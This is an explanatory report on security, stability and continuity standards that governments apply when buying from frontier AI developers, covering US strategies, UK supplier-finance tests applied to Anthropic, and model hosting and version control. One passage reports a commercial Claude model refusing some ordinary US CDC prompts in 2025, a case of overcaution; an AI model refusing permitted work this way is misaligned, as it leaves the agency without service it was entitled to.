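# Security, Stability and Continuity Standards in Government Purchasing from Frontier AI Suppliers

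## What governments ask of a technology supplier

When a government agency buys technology that it will depend on for years, it considers more than price and quality. It also wants to know whether outsiders can break into the system, whether the company will still sell roughly the same product in three years, and what will happen to the agency's work if it doesn't. Governments long ago wrote rules on these points for software, data centres and outsourced services, and they now apply them to frontier AI suppliers, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Some of these companies may become strategic vendors, a term that has no single legal definition but here means suppliers whose loss or failure would damage a government's essential work.

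### Three kinds of standard

An operational security standard protects the supplied system, its data and its maker from intrusion, theft and tampering. A typical example is a deadline for reporting security incidents. Ward & Berry's *The Revolutionary FAR Overhaul (RFO) Continues to Progress* describes a proposed US rule that would set a uniform 72-hour deadline for various security reports from contractors.

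A stability standard requires a supplier to be financially sound, well governed and predictable in how it changes its product. The UK Cabinet Office's *The Sourcing Playbook*, the central government's guide to buying services, requires every outsourcing project to meet a minimum standard when assessing the risk that a supplier will go out of business during the contract. Because a supplier's finances can worsen after it wins the contract, the Civil Service's *Assessing and monitoring the economic and financial standing of suppliers* also covers monitoring for the life of the contract.

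A continuity standard requires that the service continue, or that the government be able to replace it in time, if the supplier fails, withdraws or loses the contract. The same playbook requires suppliers of critical services to provide "resolution planning information", which helps the government prepare for a supplier's insolvency. It treats a contract as critical if an interruption would cause significant disruption. The Cabinet Office's sorting tool also takes into account how quickly and easily the buyer could switch suppliers.

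Stability and continuity standards are easy to confuse. A stability standard lowers the odds that a supplier fails, while a continuity standard covers what the agency does immediately after a failure. A rich, well-run company would pass on stability but do badly on continuity if nobody else could operate its product.

### Five points at which a government can apply them

The earliest point is the check that a bidder is fit to hold a contract at all. US law calls this "responsibility". The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for federal purchasing, lists seven general standards in *9.104-1 General standards*. A contractor must have:

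- adequate money, or the ability to get it
- the ability to meet the delivery schedule alongside its other commitments
- a satisfactory performance record
- a satisfactory record of integrity and business ethics
- the necessary organisation, controls and technical skills, or the ability to get them
- the necessary equipment and facilities, or the ability to get them
- legal eligibility for the award

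The Congressional Research Service's *Responsibility Determinations Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation* explains that the responsibility test is pass or fail, and that no contract can be awarded without a positive finding. Officials generally cannot reject a new company solely because it lacks a track record.

The Congressional Research Service distinguishes responsibility, which describes the company, from price and qualifications, which describe what it has offered. A buyer that scores bids trades one merit against another, so a bidder can earn marks for a good plan to hand the service to a successor and still lose to a cheaper rival with a poor one. A government that considers a protection indispensable should probably not rely on scoring to secure it.

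A government can instead write protections into the contract, such as incident deadlines and resolution planning. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) reports that public-sector buying guidance increasingly stresses version control, the right to roll back to an earlier version, and evaluation before a new one goes live. AI suppliers add their own terms through a contractual usage policy, which lists what the customer may not do with the model. A clause protects a party only as far as that party can detect a breach and respond to it.

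After a supplier wins a contract, officials must still authorise its system before it handles government data. At this stage they examine the system more than the firm. FedRAMP, the US programme that assesses the security of cloud services for federal agencies, carries out much of this examination. Suppliers are also reviewed. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards body, has guidance by Boyens, Smith and colleagues on managing cybersecurity risks in supply chains. One of NIST's security controls, *SR-6 Supplier Assessments and Reviews*, calls for repeated reviews of suppliers, at intervals that each organisation sets. The reviews cover foreign ownership, control or influence, and how well the supplier can assess its own subcontractors.

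Exclusion is the last resort. Governments routinely suspend or debar contractors, after procedures that give the company a hearing. US law also provides faster powers to deal with supply chain risk, the risk that someone tampers with a product to spy on, disrupt or degrade the system it serves. One of these powers, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, belongs to the US Department of Defense. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the steps in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Secretary must consult procurement officials, find in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and notify committees of Congress. Department regulations also require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. The finding about less intrusive measures ties exclusion to the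 other four points, because the case for exclusion is weak if a contract clause or a stricter authorisation would deal with the risk.

*FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* describes a proposed rewrite that would move security and supply chain restrictions into an expanded Part 40 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation.

### How a frontier model reaches a government

A government buys a trained model and the software around it. The model consists of its weights, a very large set of numbers, and whoever holds them can run the model. The government therefore needs to know whose computers hold the weights and who can access those computers.

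Governments most commonly use a model as a service. The agency sends text over a network to computers run by the supplier or a cloud company, which return an answer. If the supplier runs the computers, it can change the model, its standing instructions or its filters at any time, and it can close the account. How much the supplier sees depends on the contract. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes such an arrangement for classified work. OpenAI delivers the model only through the cloud, runs and updates the filters, and keeps its security-cleared staff involved. The company says it can independently check whether the customer is respecting OpenAI's limits. It could also terminate the contract if the government broke the terms.

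When a government buys a model through a cloud company, these powers still exist but shift to the cloud company. Amazon Bedrock, an AWS service that offers models from many developers, runs copies of each developer's software in accounts the developer cannot enter, so the developer cannot see logs or prompts, according to AWS's *Data protection*. AWS, rather than the developer, can cut off access. For some models, AWS also keeps traffic for up to 30 days to detect abuse and does not share it with outside developers, according to its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. However, AWS notes that some developers require customers to agree to human review of inputs and outputs as a condition of access.

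The other route is to run a fixed copy of the model in an environment that the government controls. The fullest public description comes from Anthropic's lawsuit over its exclusion by the Pentagon, in evidence that the government did not rebut. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the copy of Anthropic's model Claude is static once it is in place. Anthropic cannot see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. A monitoring tool scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic has no access to the scores. Updating the model requires training a new one to replace it completely, and cloud providers and the Pentagon test the new model before anyone uses it operationally. Anthropic's usage policy still applies, but only as a contractual promise that the company has no technical means to enforce.

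A system can be government-controlled without being government-owned. Anthropic's *Claude for government* offers its special models for classified environments on AWS, so a cloud company is still involved. Classified use does not determine who controls the model, since OpenAI's agreement also covers classified work and leaves OpenAI running the safety software.

### What can go wrong

The table matches nine failures to the kind of standard that addresses each.

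| Failure | Kind of standard | What a government can require |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion into the system or its data | Operational security | Access controls, monitoring, prompt incident reports |
| Theft of model weights | Operational security | Protection at the developer and at every host that holds a copy |
| Outage | Continuity | Uptime commitments, a second host or a second model |
| Retirement of a model version | Stability, then continuity | Long notice, and time to test a successor |
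| Changed behaviour after an update | Stability | Fixed versions, notice of changes, a right to roll back |
| Refusal of a task | Stability, then continuity | Disclosure of limits before award, another tool for the affected tasks |
| Insolvency | Stability before, continuity after | Financial checks, resolution planning |
| Foreign control | Operational security and continuity | Ownership reviews, a plan for a cut-off ordered abroad |
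| Political break between supplier and government | Continuity | Exit terms, a transition period, a tested substitute |

Some of these failures hardly resemble ordinary faults. If a thief copies a model's weights, the government's service runs exactly as before, but the thief can now study the model for weaknesses. A government can also lose a supplier with sound accounts and excellent security because of a political break, and then only continuity planning helps.

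Refusals are hard to deal with because they can have several causes. The model may have learned in training to decline a request, a filter outside the model may block it, or the usage policy may forbid it even though the model would comply. In 2025, a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with its partners to make the model usable there. A specially adapted model might have avoided the problem, but the agency would have had to know to ask for one.

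The way a model is delivered affects how quickly a supplier's failure harms the agency. If the supplier stops providing a hosted service, the agency can lose the model the same day, whereas a fixed copy keeps working and gradually falls behind newer models. But each fixed copy puts the weights in one more place that someone has to secure, and a copy that refuses a task will keep refusing it until it is replaced.

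Even when developers announce a model's retirement, the date can be unclear. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on 20 April 2026, while AWS listed it until 10 September, 143 days later. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) gives this as one of several cases where a model's availability depended on who was hosting it. An agency planning a replacement needs the retirement date that applies on its own host.

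### Why AI strains the older rules

Engineers can inspect a physical component against its design, but a frontier model's behaviour comes from training, and reading the weights does not reveal what the model will do with a given request. NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that US government lawyers told a court that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them as it would hardware. Evaluators can instead test a model's behaviour by giving it prompts that mimic real work and comparing its answers with baselines and with human responses. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California observed that the government's record contained no explanation of why such testing would miss drift or hidden biases. Testing could miss some, since it covers only the prompts used. But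 every supplier's model has the same problem, so opacity is a reason to test all of them and does little to help a government choose between them.

Testing also depends on the agency continuing to use the model that was tested. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that customers of ordinary software adopt a new version deliberately. A hosted model can change while its name stays the same. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in nineteen months. Abraham and Bucknall looked at nine developers and found none that published enough for an outsider to verify that the model it served was the model it had evaluated. Their study covers only public information, and a government with a contract could demand more. The hosting company Replicate already identifies each version by a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, which lets a customer check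 that nothing has changed.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) tested for unannounced changes in hosted models. Every hour for more than four months, the researchers sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints (the network addresses at which companies serve models). They recorded the probabilities each model assigned to the first piece of its reply and looked for sudden shifts in the averages. They found 37 suspected changes, but could not confirm them or tell whether the model or the server software had changed. All but three involved open-weight models, whose weights are public and which many companies host. The 19 OpenAI endpoints showed none. This suggests that who hosts a model matters at least as much as who developed it.

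The share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023. *Test Before You Deploy* cites this fall as happening "without any version change", but Chauvin and colleagues note that the underlying study compared explicitly different versions. The fall shows how much two versions under one product name can differ, which is reason enough to test each one, but it is not evidence of a secret update.

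Some changes to an AI system are security failures, but from the outside tampering can look the same as a clumsy product decision. On three occasions in 2025, users of the social network X received a version of the chatbot Grok whose standing instructions had been altered. Its maker, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two of the incidents and a bad update for the third. *AI Assurance* (2026) recommends running the same test prompts continuously, because monitors that track only errors and delays will not detect slightly worse answers.

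None of the seven US fitness standards covers whether the product will stay the same after the award. An agency can insist on a fixed version, but then it has to plan for that version's retirement. Or it can accept new versions as they are released, as users of Anthropic's hosted government application do, because Anthropic updates the application with its latest commercial releases. When the model changes this way, any approval based on tests of an earlier model soon goes out of date.

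Frontier AI also has few suppliers. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind it and produced all fifty of the top-ranked models, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). Almost every other state therefore depends for continuity on foreign companies and the foreign governments that regulate them. American agencies have several domestic suppliers, but changing models still means rewriting instructions, reconnecting tools and repeating the tests. Britain considers the speed and ease of switching when it judges whether a contract is critical, so even a fairly cheap AI contract could be critical.

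## The national strategies of 2023 and 2024

Between March 2023 and October 2024, the US government published four documents that set out what it wanted from technology suppliers: a cybersecurity strategy, a Pentagon strategy for adopting AI, a strategy for the defence industry, and a presidential memorandum on AI and national security. Only the memorandum deals directly with the companies that build frontier models, although ChatGPT was already popular when the cybersecurity strategy appeared.

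A strategy sets priorities for departments. It doesn't amend the Federal Acquisition Regulation, so a purchasing officer who wants a supplier to accept a new duty has to find the authority elsewhere, usually in a regulation, a budget office memo or the contract itself. A strategy's effect on suppliers therefore depends on the rule or budget that follows it.

### The cybersecurity strategy of March 2023

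The White House's *National Cybersecurity Strategy* (2023) argues that software makers had too little incentive to secure their products because they could use their market position to disclaim all liability by contract, leaving customers to bear the damage. The administration wanted a law to stop companies with market power from disclaiming all liability, and to set a higher standard of care for software in certain high-risk uses. A "safe harbor" would protect companies from liability if they developed their software securely, judged partly by NIST's Secure Software Development Framework.

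Such a law could have greatly affected AI suppliers, who sell hosted models largely on terms they write themselves. ITPro's *US says National Cybersecurity Strategy will focus on market resilience* describes a first implementation plan under which the administration was still working towards a long-term liability framework. Only Congress could pass the law, and it did not do so before the administration left office.

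The purchasing part of the strategy needed no new law. A 2021 executive order was already tightening the cybersecurity terms in federal contracts, and the Justice Department was using the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government, to pursue contractors who broke those terms. It could sue a company that knowingly supplied deficient cybersecurity, misrepresented its practices or failed to report breaches as agreed. This is the nearest thing to enforcement in any of the four documents, but it works mainly on commitments companies have already made, so prosecutors can't use it to enforce protections for model weights that the government never asked a company to promise.

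The strategy's provisions on continuity mostly concerned power grids, pipelines and hospitals. The White House encouraged regulators to put the availability of essential services first and to ensure that systems fail safely and recover quickly. It planned to remove, within a decade, old agency systems that could not support modern security, partly by moving to the cloud. It also promised to look for gaps in the government's authority over cloud companies, so agencies would come to depend more on suppliers while officials were still working out what they could demand of them. Finally, it promised a process for handling widely used software that its maker no longer supports, a situation roughly like that of an agency whose model version has been retired.

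The strategy describes AI as a subject for security research and as a source of risk, because AI systems "can act in ways unexpected to even their own creators". Its section on supply chains covers "untrusted suppliers" abroad and favours products developed at home or with allies, so an American AI developer would have met that test by nationality alone.

### Two Pentagon strategies, two views of updates

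The Department of Defense's *Data, Analytics, and Artificial Intelligence Adoption Strategy* (November 2023) gives buyers an order of preference called "adopt-buy-create". Officials first look for a tool that some part of the Pentagon already sponsors. If there is none, they buy one on the market. They build their own only when the mission is specific to defence and nothing available fits, as with real-time software tied to custom hardware.

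Frontier models belong to the "buy" step, as do most of the strategy's expectations of suppliers. Under the strategy, buyers should design their purchases to avoid vendor lock-in, which is dependence on one supplier that makes switching slow or costly. They should also keep "appropriate" data rights and use open standards so that companies compete on how well their models perform. The strategy doesn't define "appropriate", so an officer could not use the term to reject a bid. Its firmest deadline applied to the Pentagon's own components, which had 60 days to name an office responsible for carrying out the strategy. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office was to oversee the work and agree on performance measures later.

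The Pentagon generally wanted its infrastructure decentralised, but it made an exception for certain AI development platforms, which it told components to share because few of its people knew how to customise AI systems safely. Sharing makes sense when experts are scarce, but a shared platform built around one company's model could lock in many offices at once.

The Department of Defense's first *National Defense Industrial Strategy* is dated 2023 but came out in January 2024. It is largely about shells, submarines and minerals. It includes AI companies as one group of commercial firms outside the traditional defence industry that the Pentagon wanted to bring in. Its continuity measures are familiar from manufacturing: spare production capacity, stockpiles, several production lines and more suppliers.

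Its most useful idea for AI, found in the pages on intellectual property, is the "modular open systems approach", in which engineers divide a system into parts with published interfaces. The government needn't know what is inside a proprietary part, which becomes a "black box", but it has enough information about the part's form, fit or function for another company to offer a replacement. If no replacement exists, the government depends on the original maker for that part alone.

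Frontier models only partly suit this scheme. An agency can build software that sends the same request to either of two models, so it does not have to reconnect everything when it switches. But two models with identical interfaces will answer the same request differently, and no description of the interface specifies that difference, so the agency must still do the rest of the work of switching.

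The industrial strategy also recommends specially negotiated licences, which both sides must accept voluntarily. The Department of Defense sensibly concludes that it should negotiate while several companies are still competing, because it has much less to bargain with after the award.

The strategy acknowledges that the Pentagon generally has little bargaining power, because it is not a large buyer in most industrial markets and its low volumes and excessive customisation make it an unattractive customer. It nonetheless describes commercial suppliers' other customers as an advantage, since they keep the suppliers viable. A frontier AI developer with a large commercial business is more likely to survive the loss of a Pentagon contract, but for the same reason it can more easily refuse the Pentagon's terms. The strategy's list of ten challenges for the defence industry, which range from labour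 shortages to unfair foreign competition, does not include a dispute with an American company over how the military may use its product.

The two strategies, published about two months apart, also differ on updates. The industrial strategy warns that commercial IT can expose defence systems to "insufficient integration-tested updates and modifications". The AI strategy calls for deploying new capabilities in hours or days and managing risk "not by flawless forecasting, but by continuous deployment". The two positions are compatible if testers work alongside developers and users, as the Department of Defense intended in its AI strategy. But when a supplier updates a hosted model on its own schedule, the government's testers may not see the new version until it is running, and then the industrial strategy's warning applies. Neither document gave buyers the power to delay an update.

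### What the industrial strategy's budget paid for

The Department of Defense's *National Defense Industrial Strategy Implementation Plan* reports that the department put $74.6 billion into modernising the defence industry in fiscal year 2024. The plan for 2025 groups the work into six initiatives, starting with missiles and submarines and ending with intellectual property and data.

One item in the last group, "Advance the Data, Analytics, and AI Ecosystem", shares its name with a goal in the AI strategy. That goal covered relations with industry, while this item is about using data analysis in the Pentagon's own purchasing, for instance to spot bottlenecks among subcontractors. It sets no requirement for AI suppliers. Its timing is unclear because the plan puts it in the band of three to four years but expects completion in "FY 2029 and beyond", which the plan's timetable classes as five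 years or more.

The work on intellectual property is closer to what an AI buyer needs. The Pentagon planned to train purchasing staff to negotiate licences and combine them with open designs, also by 2029 or later. It had a small group of specialists to advise on thousands of solicitations, and it named itself as the greatest risk of failure. The plan also mentions efforts to explore whether the Pentagon's faster route for buying software could be extended to AI. The detailed performance measures are in a classified annex, so outsiders can't easily check how much progress the Pentagon made.

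### The memorandum of October 2024

The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is addressed to the Vice President, cabinet secretaries and other senior officials. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required the memorandum, which is nearly 40 pages long, according to CSIS's *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*.

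The White House memorandum on AI leadership was the first of these strategies to treat frontier developers as a group the government deals with. It made the AI Safety Institute, a body within NIST, their main point of contact and told it to seek voluntary testing of at least two frontier models before their release. It also ordered intelligence officials and other agencies to identify where a foreign power could disrupt or compromise the AI supply chain. Steidler, in *White House Memorandum on Advancing U.S. AI Leadership*, describes an increased effort to protect critical technologies from espionage.

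The memorandum placed its duties on agencies, so a developer could decline the tests without breaking any rule. AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI*, an entry in an online collection of AI laws and policies, classes the memorandum as applying mainly to the government rather than the private sector. The memorandum also set up a working group of Pentagon and intelligence officials to recommend changes in purchasing rules to the council that writes the Federal Acquisition Regulation.

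### Europe and Australia

The European Commission's Economic Security Strategy of June 2023 covers whole economies, while the American documents focus more on products and industries. It sorts the risks into four groups: fragile supply chains, attacks on critical infrastructure, leakage of sensitive technology, and foreign governments using economic dependence as a weapon. The US strategies treat the last of these, a continuity problem, mainly as a matter of Chinese suppliers, but a European government could apply the same reasoning to American suppliers. In October 2023 the Commission named AI among four technologies whose risks it wanted to assess first with member states. It planned to act through risk assessments, investment screening and export controls, and neither the strategy nor the October list included guidance on what purchasing officers should put in contracts.

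Australia's 2023–2030 Cyber Security Strategy, published in November 2023, is closer to the American cybersecurity strategy in its focus on secure products and protected infrastructure. It included about A$587 million in new funding and promised a framework for assessing the national security risks of technology vendors. That framework could in principle cover an AI developer, though the strategy treats AI mainly as an emerging technology to use safely. The Cyber Security Act 2024 put parts of the strategy into law, including security standards for smart devices and a requirement that many businesses report ransom payments.

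### M-24-18, where US aims became instructions

Memo M-24-18, dated 24 September 2024, was the most practical of these documents. In it, the Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office, told US agencies how to buy AI. The memo did not cover national security systems, the government systems used for intelligence, military command, weapons and similar purposes, so it did not apply to the Pentagon's most sensitive uses of AI.

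The memo turned the general aim of avoiding lock-in into things an officer could ask for: transfer of knowledge from the supplier to the agency, portable data and models, clear licensing and transparent prices. Portable models are the hardest of these to obtain, because a frontier developer is very unlikely to hand over its weights when a contract ends. The agency can realistically take only its own material, such as its instructions, its test questions and the records of earlier answers. Securing these would make the next supplier's job much easier, even without any right to the model.

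To promote competition, the memo encouraged agencies to describe the result they wanted and let bidders propose how to achieve it, which helps newcomers compete with a company whose product the agency already uses. On security, contracts for AI that could affect people's rights or safety were to require suppliers to report serious incidents and malfunctions, usually within 72 hours. Some provisions were mandatory and others were recommendations, so agencies kept a good deal of discretion, though officials could now be asked to explain why they had left out a mandatory term.

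### Did the strategies set a standard for AI suppliers?

The same requests recur across the national strategies of 2023 and 2024: suppliers should develop securely, report incidents, come from a trusted country and avoid locking customers in. A company reading the strategies in 2024 could arguably have guessed much of what later contracts would contain, and some suppliers probably prepared accordingly.

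In purchasing, a standard has to be a requirement that a supplier can fail to meet. Someone has to check whether the supplier meets it, and failure has to have consequences for the supplier. The table compares the strategies on that basis.

| Strategy | Security | Stability | Continuity | Names AI developers? | Binds a purchasing officer? | Rule or budget meant to carry it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
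| US cybersecurity, March 2023 | Secure development, incident reports, trusted sources | A process for unsupported software | Available services and quick recovery in critical infrastructure | No; AI is a risk and a research topic | No, though existing contract rules do | Contract rules, False Claims Act suits, yearly budget guidance |
| Pentagon AI adoption, November 2023 | Existing cybersecurity policy, protection from theft | Continuous testing with users | No lock-in, data rights, open standards | No; only "vendors" and "industry" | No | Chief Digital and AI Office, with guidance to follow |
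| US defence industry, January 2024 | Supplier cybersecurity, limits on hostile ownership | Health of small suppliers, warning on untested updates | Spare capacity, stockpiles, more suppliers, modular design | Only as possible new suppliers | No | Implementation plan and existing industrial programmes |
| US memorandum on AI, October 2024 | Protection from foreign spying, voluntary model tests | Very little | A study of weak points in the AI supply chain | Yes, as a group | No | Deadlines for agencies, proposals for new purchasing rules |
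| EU economic security, June 2023 | Infrastructure security, technology leakage | No test of individual suppliers | Supply chains, dependence used as a weapon | No; AI is a priority technology in a follow-up list | No | Risk assessments, investment screening, export controls |
| Australian cybersecurity, November 2023 | Secure products, review of vendor risks | No test of individual suppliers | Protection of critical infrastructure | No; AI is an emerging technology | No | About A$587 million, Cyber Security Act 2024 |

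The stability column has the fewest entries. None of the American strategies required a frontier developer to show that its finances were sound or to give notice before changing a model, even though the Pentagon had already identified the risk of untested updates. The security column has more entries, but most of them restate duties that already applied to any software supplier.

The strategies are useful despite the "no" in every row. Officials use them to justify budgets and draft regulations, and a supplier that ignores them may regret it later. But they only set an agenda for buyers. M-24-18 came much closer to a standard. Its requirements for new solicitations took effect on 23 March 2025, and the Trump administration rescinded the memorandum on 3 April.

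### What survived in 2025 and 2026

The replacement, M-25-22, still addressed lock-in and added a preference for American AI. Concern about lock-in therefore continued under a new president, although the document that first turned it into instructions had little time to take effect.

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office, in January 2025. The revocation did not itself cancel the national security memorandum that the order had called for, but the same day Trump told his national security adviser to review all of the Biden-era national security memoranda and recommend which to rescind. In June 2025 the AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which continued to test models by agreement with their developers.

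Cybersecurity terms fared worse. Shortly before leaving office, Biden ordered new contract rules requiring software suppliers to send the government evidence of secure development. Trump removed that requirement in June 2025. In January 2026 the budget office also dropped an older government-wide requirement that suppliers attest to their development practices, and let each agency decide what proof it needed. A new national cyber strategy followed in March. The government could still sue suppliers over broken promises under the False Claims Act, but agencies now had fewer standard promises to rely on. In July 2025 Illumina, a maker of gene-sequencing machines, agreed to pay $9.8 million to settle claims under the act over the cybersecurity of products it had sold to agencies.

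The Pentagon's new AI strategy of January 2026 called for contracts that permit any lawful use of a model. The industrial strategy's goal of a wider choice of suppliers continued with less disruption. Schadlow and Dressler, writing for the Hudson Institute, report that the 2025 National Security Strategy also called for new entrants of all sizes, including large commercial firms, and that the Pentagon created an office for industrial base growth to help bring them in. The House Armed Services Committee's summary of a defence bill for fiscal 2027, *FY27 NDAA Rebuilding the Arsenal of Freedom*, includes a required second source for solid rocket motors and better collaboration on data rights. Both ideas were in the 2023 strategy.

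Strategies abroad changed less. The European Commission built on its 2023 strategy with a further communication on economic security in December 2025, and Australia's strategy runs until 2030.

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 applied these industrial ideas to AI most directly. It proposed a purchasing service that would let any federal agency choose among several models. It also recommended that the Pentagon sign agreements with cloud companies for priority access to computing power in a national emergency, much as the industrial strategy had called for spare factory capacity for munitions. The Pentagon would still need a developer willing to supply a model to run on those computers.

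## Britain's rules for suppliers it cannot afford to lose

On 15 January 2018 Carillion, a British construction and services company with around 45,000 employees, declared insolvency. Its staff cleaned hospitals, cooked school meals and maintained prisons and military housing under about 420 contracts with the British public sector. These services had to continue while the courts dealt with Carillion's debts. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the government's handling of the collapse of Carillion* (2018) describes how the Official Receiver, a state employee who winds up failed companies, took over Carillion's assets and contracts. The government paid to keep the services running.

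The Construction Index's *Cost of Carillion collapse to taxpayer put at £148m* gives the expected total cost of the liquidation as £522 million, including £50 million for PwC, the accountants who managed it. After income from the contracts and other recoveries, the Cabinet Office had to pay about £148 million of this. Other public bodies also had costs, notably for two half-built hospitals that opened years late.

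Carillion issued a severe profit warning in July 2017, and after its last warning that year the government considered giving it the highest risk rating. According to PoliticsHome's *Official spending watchdog*, Carillion convinced ministers that this would make matters worse. The argument was plausible, because lenders may pull out when they learn that a large customer has lost confidence in a company. But by accepting it, the government withheld the rating when it would have been most useful. An AI developer that depends on investors' money could make the same argument.

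Amyas Morse, then head of the National Audit Office, said that the government needed to understand its major suppliers' finances and avoid suppliers that were already weakened. In February 2019 the Cabinet Office issued *The Outsourcing Playbook*, which Gowling WLG's *What you need to know about the Sourcing Playbook* traces to the Carillion collapse. The playbook became *The Sourcing Playbook* in 2021.

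### Strategic suppliers and critical contracts

The Cabinet Office keeps a list of strategic suppliers, most of which earn more than £100 million a year from several departments. Officials can also add a company that is especially important in its sector. Microsoft and Amazon Web Services have long been on the list. A central team monitors these companies' finances and shares what it learns with the departments that use them. But if a department buys a model through Amazon, it pays Amazon, so the model's developer could become essential well before its own government sales reached £100 million.

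Departments also sort individual contracts into Gold, Silver and Bronze, with Gold the most critical. The Cabinet Office's *Assessing and monitoring the Economic and Financial Standing of Suppliers guidance note*, updated in March 2026, bases the depth of the financial check on this ranking. A commercial credit score may be enough for a Bronze contract, but officials normally apply eight standard tests for Silver and Gold. Central government bodies must follow the guidance or explain why they haven't. Northern Ireland's Department of Finance's *Sourcing Toolkit Section 3* (2026) covers similar topics for public bodies there.

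The bidder enters its financial figures in a spreadsheet, which calculates the ratios and assigns a risk level to each. The bidder can see the results and explain why a bad one might be misleading. A poor result does not automatically disqualify it, and officials can let a risky bidder continue if it agrees to protections such as a guarantee from its parent company. Officials check the winner's finances again immediately before the award, and should refuse the contract if these have deteriorated unacceptably.

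### The eight tests applied to Anthropic

Anthropic is a good test case because it grew very fast, lost money, and published its accounts in October 2026 before listing on the stock market. The table uses its results for the twelve months to June 2026, and applies the thresholds for information technology companies where they differ from the general thresholds. EBITDA is operating profit before depreciation and amortisation, a rough measure of the cash a business generates.

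| Test | Lower risk | Higher risk | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue ÷ annual contract value | Above 2 | Below 1 | 197 for a $100 million contract (illustrative): lower risk |
| Operating profit ÷ revenue | Above 10% | Below 5% | About −34%: higher risk |
| Net debt ÷ EBITDA | Below 3 | Above 3.5 | Depends on the treatment of convertible notes |
| Net debt and pension deficit ÷ EBITDA | Below 4.5 | Above 5 | The same, assuming no pension deficit (illustrative) |
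| Operating profit ÷ interest paid | Above 4.5 | Below 3 | Zero: higher risk |
| Current assets, less stock ÷ current liabilities | Above 1 | Below 0.8 | At least 6.6 with liabilities of $20 billion, leaving out the notes (illustrative): lower risk |
| Total assets − total liabilities | Above zero | Below zero | Depends on the notes |
| Exposure to other group companies ÷ gross assets | Below 25% | Above 50% | Zero if the parent company bids and has no such exposure (illustrative): lower risk |

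Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses and $131.7 billion cash* reports that Anthropic had an operating loss of $8.06 billion on revenue of $4.59 billion in 2025. In the first half of 2026, the loss was $693 million on revenue of $16.29 billion. Under the guidance, twelve-month figures are preferable because they smooth out seasonal swings. Combining the second half of 2025 with the first half of 2026 gives an operating loss of about $6.6 billion on revenue of about $19.7 billion. Excluding a one-off $1.5 billion legal settlement in 2025 would still leave a loss.

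Officials generally count an operating loss as zero profit, which makes the ratio of profit to interest zero too. A loss-making company that pays interest therefore fails two of the eight tests, however much cash it has. Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June.

The debt tests are stranger because their results depend on how Anthropic's convertible notes are classified. Anthropic raised billions of dollars through these notes, a form of debt that later turns into shares. When the company's valuation rose, the accounting value of the notes rose too, which produced most of a $72.4 billion charge in the first half of 2026. If the notes stood at an illustrative $150 billion and counted as debt, they would exceed Anthropic's cash by about $18 billion and its total assets by almost $3 billion. Since its EBITDA was almost certainly negative, Anthropic would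 then fail both debt tests and the test of net assets, bringing its total failures to five. If the notes counted as shares instead, Anthropic would probably pass all three tests, because companies with more cash than debt automatically rate as lower risk.

So a company can look weaker on these tests because investors value it more highly. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, argues for treating the notes as already converted, which seems right for judging whether the company can pay its bills. British officials could do this, since the guidance allows adjustments for events after the accounts close. But they would need to know why the ratio was bad, and a contract manager looking only at the spreadsheet might not know that.

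The same tests would be harder to apply to OpenAI, which had not published full accounts. Zitron (2026), in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, reported from audited documents that the company lost around $38.5 billion in 2025. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*, put revenue at $13 billion, which, with spending of $34 billion, implies an operating margin of roughly −160%. A department considering OpenAI for a Gold contract would have to obtain its audited accounts, or other independent support if the law did not require an audit. Google would find the tests much easier to meet, because its parent Alphabet makes large profits from other businesses.

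### What the ratios leave out

None of the eight tests counts what a company has promised to buy in future years. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that Anthropic had commitments of about $895.4 billion at the end of September, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. That is about thirteen years of revenue at Anthropic's third-quarter rate. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* reports a further $150 billion to $175 billion in possible payments under deals without a fixed price.

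Anthropic can leave some of these contracts more easily than others. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) reports that from 2027 Anthropic can cancel a lease of computing power from SpaceX with 90 days' notice, but a $110 billion deal with Amazon runs until 2036. It also reports that five customers provided about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, a concentration that the British tests don't measure either.

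The immediate danger looks small. Only $69.8 billion of the commitments falls due within a year, and Anthropic's cash was almost twice that even before it sold shares in November. The sale raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). A department signing a one-year contract could reasonably accept the risk, whatever the operating margin.

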